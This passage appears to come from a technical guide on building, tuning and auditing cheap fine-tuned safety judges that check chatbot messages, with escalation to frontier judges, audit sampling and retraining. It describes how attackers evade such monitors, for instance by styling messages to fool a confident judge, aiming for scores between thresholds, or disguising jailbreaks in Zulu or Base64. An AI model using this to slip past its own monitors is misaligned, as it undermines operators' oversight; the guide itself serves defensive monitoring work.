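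The time saved grows with the length of the message. At 8,000 tokens, the first token arrived after 30 ms instead of 486 ms, not counting the 417 ms the backbone needed to read the prompt. Ten checks would take about 0.7 seconds of work instead of 4.9. At 655 tokens, the saving per check was only 8 ms. His code also copied the cache for each adapter, so it saved much less memory than a shared cache would.

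vLLM keeps the caches of different adapters apart, so this kind of reuse can't happen by accident. An operator who builds it deliberately has effectively created a new judge and needs to run the gold set again. With training runs of ten minutes, retraining the adapters as activated ones is a better use of time.

### What the published results are worth

Kliukovkin's review covers 62 systems for serving many adapters, and it gives good reason to distrust headline speeds. Of these systems, 27 use "vLLM" as a baseline, but the name refers to at least five different set-ups. In 17 papers it means vLLM's own support for multiple adapters. In six it means merged copies of the model, in three the backbone with no adapters, in three an engine that shares its hardware with a separate training program, and in one a system that swaps whole models in and out. (Three papers use two of these.)

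Reported speedups depend heavily on the baseline. dLoRA reports up to 57.9 times the throughput of vLLM, but its baseline used vLLM to serve merged copies of a 70B model. EpiLoRA was 5–9% faster than a tuned version of vLLM's own multi-adapter support, and an operator who already uses that support should expect gains closer to EpiLoRA's. LoRazor used the same fair baseline, and its advantage on Llama grew from 1.04-fold with four adapters to about 2.6-fold with 128.

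The main experiments in these papers use fewer adapters than the titles suggest. Across the 47 systems with a reported adapter count, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only four used 1,000 or more. The larger numbers often come from a separate test with random weights or copies of a few trained adapters. This weakness matters less for safety checks, since few operators have more than 20 checks.

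A bigger problem is that the test traffic doesn't match a safety system's, which sends the same message to every adapter. Most of the tests send each request to one adapter, and many make a few adapters much more popular than the rest. Only nine of the 62 systems address sharing a cache between adapters, and all but one of those either need retrained adapters or change the outputs slightly. Kliukovkin also found no public record of real language-model traffic that shows which adapter each request used, so researchers have to make up those assignments.

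His own counts are somewhat uncertain because he ran none of the systems, and his second reading changed at least one entry in about nine out of ten records. But the differences between baselines are far too large for coding errors to explain.

An operator can measure capacity in an afternoon, before training any checks, by creating as many random adapters as there will be checks and sending every logged message to all of them. Random adapters work because the values in an adapter don't affect its speed, which is why Li, Greenewald and colleagues used them in their speed tests. The test should use the engine version, adapter rank and prompt layout planned for production. The operator should raise the rate at which messages arrive until the slowest 5% of verdicts take longer than a customer should have to wait.

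## Escalating doubtful cases and keeping the checks accurate

The operator can accept a distilled judge's clear verdicts and send doubtful messages to a frontier judge or a person, which makes the flags much more reliable for a small extra cost. But escalation can't catch a violation that the distilled judge confidently passed, so the operator also has to review a sample of the passed messages, and keep doing so as customers, attackers and the chatbot change.

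### Two thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google study of cheap classifiers for cyberattack requests, uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If s is the small judge's score:

- s ≤ τ₁: the message passes
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: the frontier judge decides
- s ≥ τ₂: the system flags the message

In the earlier prompt-injection example, 1,000 of the million daily messages are attacks. If the operator sets τ₁ so that 3% of safe messages score above it, and τ₂ so that only 0.01% do, then by the bell-curve estimate the small judge flags 388 attacks and 100 safe messages outright. Another 30,422 messages, 552 of them attacks, go to the frontier judge. If it catches 97% of those attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the safe messages, the two judges together catch 923 attacks with 399 false alarms. The small judge alone would catch about 558 attacks with 500 false alarms.

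The 1% figure is probably optimistic, because the escalated safe messages are the ones that look most like attacks. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeat most of a small judge's confident errors. If the frontier judge wrongly flags 5% of the escalated safe messages instead of 1%, false alarms rise to about 1,600 a day and precision falls from 70% to 37%. The operator should therefore test the frontier judge on a sample of escalated messages as well as on the gold set.

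When violations are this rare, τ₂ saves almost no money. Sending the 488 top-scoring messages to the frontier judge too would cost $1.76 a day, at $0.0036 each, and might clear some of the 100 false alarms. The main reason to keep τ₂ is speed, since a frontier judge can take several seconds.

A cheaper model is sometimes a better choice for escalation than the most expensive one. In the Google study, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a better trade-off between cost and error than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget, though the error bars mostly overlapped. Combining a cheap classifier with a language model could also beat the language model alone. Past a certain point, escalating more messages made the results worse because the language model overruled the classifier's correct verdicts. Zhang's cascade showed the same effect, beating its own largest judge.

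### What escalation costs

If e is the share of messages escalated, the average cost per message is

c = c_small + e × c_frontier

If the small judge costs $0.00002 per message, the frontier judge costs $0.0036, and 5% of messages are escalated, the average cost is $0.00002 + $0.00018 = $0.0002 per message. This is 18 times cheaper than sending every message to the frontier judge. Even if the small judge were free, the saving would be only 20-fold, which is 1 divided by the fraction of messages escalated.

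| Share escalated | Cost per message | Saving | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00002 | 180-fold | no limit |
| 1% | $0.000056 | 64-fold | 100-fold |
| 5% | $0.0002 | 18-fold | 20-fold |
| 20% | $0.00074 | 4.9-fold | 5-fold |
| 50% | $0.0018 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

When 5% of cases are escalated, the frontier judge accounts for 90% of the total cost. Improving the small judge so that it escalates fewer cases therefore saves far more money than making it cheaper to run.

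The formula assumes that escalated messages cost as much as average ones, but hard cases can cost more. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade from Jev, the commercial classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch also studied, to GPT-6 Astra. The task was mostly to pick the better of two answers. On 1,610 pairs, the cascade escalated 31% and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. Its fee was 41% of GPT-6's, above the roughly 32% that the formula predicts, probably because GPT-6 reasoned for longer on the difficult pairs.

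The saving also depends heavily on the workload. The cascade escalated 25% of ordinary preference pairs and 65% of hard factual, mathematical and coding questions. In a live test on two further workloads, where Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of cases and saved only a quarter of the fee. An operator whose check needs that much escalation would do better to improve the adapter or prompt a cheaper model.

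Attackers can also raise the operator's costs by sending messages written to score between the thresholds. A million of these would cost $3,600, so each account needs a limit on escalations. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens to escalated messages when the frontier judge's API is down. Holding them is reasonable when the check comes before a payment, but for a rudeness check it may be fine to let them through and review them later.

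### Thresholds with a guarantee

Trying several thresholds on labelled data and choosing the cheapest one that meets the target often fails on new data, because that threshold usually only just passed, sometimes by luck.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, add a safety margin. Their judge accepts a case if its confidence is at least λ and otherwise passes it to the next, stronger judge. If even the last judge isn't confident, the system gives no verdict. The method promises that

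P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

and the promise holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled examples. To find λ, the researchers start near 1 and lower it step by step. At each step they count the accepted cases and the disagreements with people, then compute an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They stop before that limit exceeds α.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%. If the judge accepts 100 cases and disagrees with people on five, the upper limit is 9.1%, so the threshold passes. With eight disagreements the limit is 12.6%, and the threshold fails even though the observed rate is below 10%.

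Jung and colleagues tested this on people's preferences between chatbot answers, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the judges and 500 labelled examples. The target was 85% agreement, which GPT-4 couldn't reach when it judged every case. The cascade met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, compared with 54% for GPT-4 with a threshold chosen from the observed agreement rate alone.

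To keep its guarantee, the cascade gave no verdict on 37% of cases, which somebody else would have to decide. Measuring confidence in that test also meant asking each judge five times, each time with different example annotations in the prompt, so the whole cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per case. Asking each judge once is clearly better value, because it lowered the cost to 0.66 of GPT-4's and reduced coverage only from 63% to 61%.

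Two other groups found almost the same failure rate for thresholds without a margin. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) required a safety cascade to be at least 80% accurate. Thresholds chosen from the observed accuracy missed that requirement in 44% of 500 trials, compared with 6% for thresholds chosen with a statistical test. With the test, the cascade escalated 45% of messages instead of 21%, and a third of the trials produced no acceptable threshold. Li and colleagues estimate that, with roughly 100 local labels, adding a margin cuts the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

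A guarantee about overall agreement is unsuitable for rare harms because a judge that passes everything could meet it. The operator can instead apply the same statistics to violations alone. With 200 gold violations sorted by score, the operator can set τ₁ just below the sixth-lowest, so that five of them pass without escalation. The operator can then be 90% confident that no more than 4.6% of such violations will score below τ₁. The frontier judge may still miss some of the violations it receives.

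Any such guarantee requires live messages to resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues' method still met its targets when the answers came from chatbots outside the labelled set, but an attacker who disguises messages in new ways is a harder test. The step-by-step search also works best when higher confidence reliably means fewer errors. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that this can fail, and trains a separate model to estimate confidence.

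### When the small judge's confidence is a poor guide

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models scored educational assessments and escalated uncertain cases to a larger model from the same family. This cut costs by 49% with GPT models, 76% with Claude and 81% with Gemini. But with Gemini, agreement with human scores fell measurably because the small model's confidence was a weak predictor of whether it was right.

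Even an informative score has a second weakness. It doesn't reflect whether the frontier judge would do any better. Pona and colleagues therefore train a second small classifier to predict the benefit of escalating, which they define as

v = P_frontier(correct label) − P_small(correct label)

The benefit of escalating a message, v, is near 1 when the small judge gets the message badly wrong and the frontier judge gets it right. It is negative when escalation does harm. In the experiment, the small judge reads a 1B Llama model's activations to decide whether a conversation is high-stakes, and the frontier judge is Gemma-3-27B. When up to 35% of messages could be escalated, choosing them by predicted benefit was 2.8 points more accurate than choosing the most uncertain ones.

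In one example, a user asks how best to damage someone's car. The small judge rated this low-stakes with high confidence. The message ranked 100th by uncertainty in a batch of 128, so the usual rule of escalating the most uncertain messages would not have escalated it, but the second classifier did. That classifier is far from reliable, since its predictions correlated only weakly (0.33) with the true benefit of escalating.

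An operator could train a similar predictor as another adapter, using messages that someone has labelled and both judges have already judged. The small judge must not have trained on any of these messages, or it will look more accurate than it is.

### Choosing which judges to call

Operators with several larger judges available need to decide which to call. Zhu and colleagues start with an empty panel and a small labelled set. They add whichever judge most reduces the squared error on held-out examples, and stop when no remaining judge reduces it by more than 0.005. They then repeat the search within groups of messages, such as those a first classifier labelled safe, because a judge that adds little overall may still help in one group.

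The method is good at avoiding redundant judges. Adding four exact copies of one judge to the pool didn't change the selected panel, but it made a reliability-weighted vote of the whole pool worse.

The evidence for sending different groups to different judges is weak for safety tasks. The method beat the best single judge on JailbreakBench by 1.8 points, or about three cases in a test set of 149, and the confidence intervals for the error overlap. It chose an extra judge for the "safe" group in only four of ten random splits, and for the "unsafe" group in two. It also used verdicts from a GPT-4 classifier that came with the dataset, so the reported number of calls leaves out one that a live system would have to make. A distilled judge's score could replace those verdicts at almost no cost. Until an operator has several hundred labelled violations, a single well-tested frontier judge is the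 simpler choice.

### Confident misses

In the prompt-injection example, 60 attacks a day score below τ₁ and pass immediately, so neither the frontier judge nor a reviewer sees them. If attackers find a new way to disguise attacks and the number rises to 600, the escalation rate barely changes and every verdict on the escalated messages may still be right.

Judges are confidently wrong more often on some material than on others. In Li and colleagues' tests on preference pairs, Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 12–21% of its errors. Its confidence predicted its errors less well when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. An attacker can exploit this weakness by choosing the style of a message.

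The remedy is to send some passed messages to the frontier judge or to people anyway. If a random sample of 3,000 passed messages contains no misses, the miss rate is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule used earlier for false alarms.

A 0.1% upper bound on the share of attacks among passed messages is too loose if attacks themselves are that rare. In the example, 969,090 messages pass each day, and 0.1% of them would be 969 attacks, more than the 940 attacks that score above τ₁. A clean audit therefore can't rule out that the judge misses half of all attacks. With the actual 60 misses, a sample of 3,000 passed messages would contain no attacks 83% of the time.

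Lowering the limit to 0.01% requires reading 30,000 messages. The frontier judge can do this for $108, whereas a person would need 1,000 hours at two minutes per message. It is therefore more practical for the frontier judge to read the sample and for people to read whatever it flags. The limit then applies only to violations the frontier judge can recognise. If that judge was also the teacher, the student may have learned to miss the same violations, so people should read a few hundred of the messages the judge cleared, or a different company's model should do the audit.

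### Sampling where misses are likely

Under the same bell-curve estimate, about 44 of the 60 missed attacks score just below τ₁, in a band that holds 7% of all traffic. The other 16 are spread over the 90% of traffic that scores below that band.

| Passed messages | Messages a day | Missed attacks | Expected in a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below τ₁ | 69,974 | 44 | 1.9 |
| All lower scores | 899,116 | 16 | 0.05 |
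| All passed messages together | 969,090 | 60 | 0.19 |

Sampling the band finds ten times as many misses for the same money. To estimate the total, the operator scales up each band separately:

total misses ≈ Σ N_b × m_b / n_b

Here N_b is the number of messages in band b, n_b the number sampled and m_b the number of misses found. Finding two misses in 3,000 messages from the upper band gives an estimate of about 47 a day in that band. But if 3,000 messages from the lower band contain no misses, that band could still have up to 900. Sampling by score therefore finds misses faster but doesn't prove that few remain.

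When choosing which passed messages to review, the source of a message can be a better guide than its score. Attackers tend to retry, so if an account has sent a confirmed attack, it is worth reading all of its passed messages. It is also worth taking larger samples from new customers, newly supported languages and conversations that ended in a complaint. A second check can also help find missed attacks. If the personal-data check flags a reply, the customer's earlier messages may contain an injection that the injection check missed.

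Part of the sample should stay random, because the other methods only cover cases where somebody already expects trouble. To track recall directly, an operator can also have staff write new attacks each month and send them through the live system. This works well for known kinds of attack but doesn't measure recall on unknown ones.

### Newer chatbots and new topics

A check on replies can lose accuracy when the operator upgrades the chatbot, even if the judge and the policy stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this by training judges on answers from older, weaker models and testing them on answers from newer, stronger ones. In each test, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer to a difficult mathematics problem, shown in both orders, and had to choose the right one each time. They used three backbones, with 8 to 24 billion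 weights, and three training methods.

All nine judges did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on newer answers improved all nine, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Judges built with plain supervised training on correct outputs, the method closest to the one used for most distilled judges, lost 0.9 to 4.1 points of accuracy on newer answers, but retraining gained only 0.3 to 2.0. Stale training data therefore has a smaller effect for these judges than the drop suggests. On the Llama backbone, accuracy fell 4.1 points and retraining recovered only 0.3. Most of that drop must come from the newer answers being harder to judge, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. Retraining the adapter after a chatbot upgrade is still cheap enough to be routine, but it may not restore the old accuracy.

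Retraining judges on newer answers changed their performance on older ones by −3.3 to +2.1 points, so an operator running two chatbot versions can usually use the same judge for both. In a further test, the researchers continued training the old judge on new answers instead of starting over. On two backbones, this judge came within a point of one trained only on newer answers, but on Llama it fell 3.3 points short.

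New questions reduced judges' accuracy more than new models did. Accuracy was up to 10.2 points lower on problems absent from training than on new answers to problems seen in training, and it dropped in 17 of 18 comparisons. If this carries over to safety checks, launching a new product that customers ask about could reduce a judge's accuracy more than upgrading the chatbot. Singh and colleagues tested only mathematics and exam-style questions, so the size of the effect on a refund or privacy check is unknown.

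### Absorbing new attacks

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that updates itself when it meets an unfamiliar kind of attack. The guard is a GPT-2 model with 137 million weights, trained on the Aegis prompts. It averages a prompt's activations into one vector and measures how far that vector is from the averages for safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If both distances are unusually large, the guard treats the prompt as out of distribution.

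This method caught about 95% of 1,050 prompts disguised by ten known jailbreak methods. It also marked roughly 3.5% of 954 ordinary prompts as unfamiliar, a figure calculated from the published precision. At that rate, a product with a million messages a day would have about 35,000 false leads daily.

The researchers then trained a rank-32 adapter on the detected attacks, one prompt at a time, and tested it on 50 held-out prompts of the same kind. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, and Llama Guard after four. Prompts in Zulu or Base64, which encodes text as a string of characters, took longer. A single guard trained on all ten attacks in turn caught every held-out prompt.

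These numbers are less impressive than they seem, because every update taught the guard that a prompt was unsafe, and the tests didn't include harmless prompts in the same formats. A guard that had learned to block everything in Base64 would get a perfect score, but it would also block an encoded image pasted in by a programmer. Learning an attack from two examples suggests such a shortcut.

The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning supports the suspicion. After the updates, the LoRA version had an F1 of about 0.85 on ordinary prompts, and the fully fine-tuned version had 0.80 for all ten attacks. Two thirds of those prompts are unsafe, so if F1 refers to the unsafe class, a guard that flagged every prompt would score 0.80. Full fine-tuning probably made the guard flag almost everything. LoRA did less damage, and its F1 hardly changed during the updates, but 0.85 is only 0.05 higher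 than the score for flagging every prompt.

An operator can use the detector without the automatic updates. Unfamiliar messages are good candidates for escalation, even when the judge scores them as safe. If the judge were trained on them without review, anyone could make it block odd but harmless messages by sending many of them.

Operators also have little need to update the adapter one prompt at a time, because retraining a 3B adapter from scratch on all the old and new labels takes about ten minutes and costs less than 50 cents. The new data should contain harmless messages in the same format as each new attack. If an attack is doing damage in the meantime, the operator can lower τ₁ or send every message in the suspicious format to the frontier judge.

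### Changing the policy, the teacher or the backbone

When the policy changes, some labels become wrong. The operator rewrites the check, has people relabel the affected gold messages, tests the teacher's new prompt on them, and relabels the training data before retraining. If the change affects only one clause, such as whether vouchers count as refunds, only the rows that mention vouchers need new labels. Until the new adapter is ready, the operator can use a keyword search to find affected messages and have the frontier judge check them against the new rule.

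Replacing the teacher is less urgent, because the student runs without it after training and keeps working when the provider retires it. But if the teacher also judges escalated messages, its replacement affects live verdicts immediately, so the new model has to pass the gold set before it is used. A new teacher may also apply the definition differently. To check, the operator can have it relabel 1,000 old training messages. If many labels change, the new teacher should relabel the whole set so that the training data doesn't mix two interpretations.

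Replacing the backbone affects every check, because each adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. On a model of a different size, the adapter's matrices usually won't fit. On a newer model of the same size, they may load without an error but produce meaningless scores. The operator has to retrain all the adapters, choose new thresholds and repeat every test. Storing the same backbone at lower precision may not require retraining, but it still shifts the scores, so the checks need retesting.

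The labels are ordinary text, so they can be reused with a new backbone. Retraining ten checks, with 12 training runs each, takes 20 GPU-hours and costs about $55. Resetting the thresholds costs more. If a reviewer spends ten hours per check reading the highest-scoring messages, as in the method described earlier, ten checks take 100 hours and cost $4,000 at $40 an hour. A hundred checks would take 1,000 hours. An operator should therefore try a new backbone on the two or three weakest checks first, and move the rest only if those improve substantially.

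### What to log and when to retrain

The following schedule suits a product with about a million messages a day. The intervals are judgement calls, and a smaller product could use longer ones.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every message | Record the score, the action, any frontier verdict, and the versions of the adapter, backbone, prompt template, thresholds and serving software |
| Daily | Run the gold set through the live system; compare flag and escalation rates by source and language with earlier weeks |
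| Weekly | Have the frontier judge read 3,000 near misses and 3,000 random passed messages; people read what it flags |
| Monthly | Have people label 200 escalated messages without seeing the frontier verdict |
| Every three months | Retrain on old and new labels, and release the new adapter only if it does better |

The weekly audit costs about $22 in frontier calls. The daily gold-set run detects faults such as a wrong adapter or an edited template. It can't detect drift, because the same judge gives the same messages practically the same scores. Drift shows up in the rates and the audits. With 30,000 escalations a day, chance moves the count by only a few hundred, so a jump of several thousand means the traffic or the software has changed.

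A confirmed new type of attack, a new policy, a chatbot upgrade, or a clear fall in recall justifies retraining at once. To measure recall on recent violations, the operator needs cases found independently of the judge, through complaints or random audits. If the judge caught 94% of violations at release but catches only 85 of 100 recent ones, the fall is probably real, since the 95% confidence interval for recent recall is about 77% to 91%, which excludes 94%.

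The frontier judge has already labeled the escalated messages, which makes them convenient training data. But nearly all of them are borderline, and the next adapter will learn any mistakes the frontier judge made on them. Mixing them with random traffic and the original labeled data limits both problems. Confirmed misses are the most valuable additions. The operator should put some in the training data and some in the gold set, keeping all variants of an attack in the same set.

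### Releasing and rolling back

Before a new adapter replaces the old one, the two can run side by side for a day without affecting any customer. For a million messages, this takes under six GPU-hours, or about $15. People then read a couple of hundred messages on which the two adapters disagree, which is more informative than reading random ones. If the new adapter is better, it handles 5% of traffic at first and the rest a few days later.

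The adapter, its thresholds and its prompt template have to change together, because a threshold chosen for one adapter can be badly wrong for another. Adapters are small, so the operator can keep every past version in storage and the previous one loaded on the GPU under its own name. To roll back, the operator directs requests to the old name and doesn't need to load files into a running server.

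Before the release, the operator should write down what would trigger a rollback, such as flags doubling within an hour or recall dropping on the gold set. After a policy change, the old adapter still applies the old rule, so the fallback has to be the frontier judge with the new prompt. After a backbone change, rolling back requires the old backbone and all its adapters. For ten checks, these take about 7 GB together, so an 80 GB GPU can hold them beside the new set until the new set has run for a few weeks without trouble.
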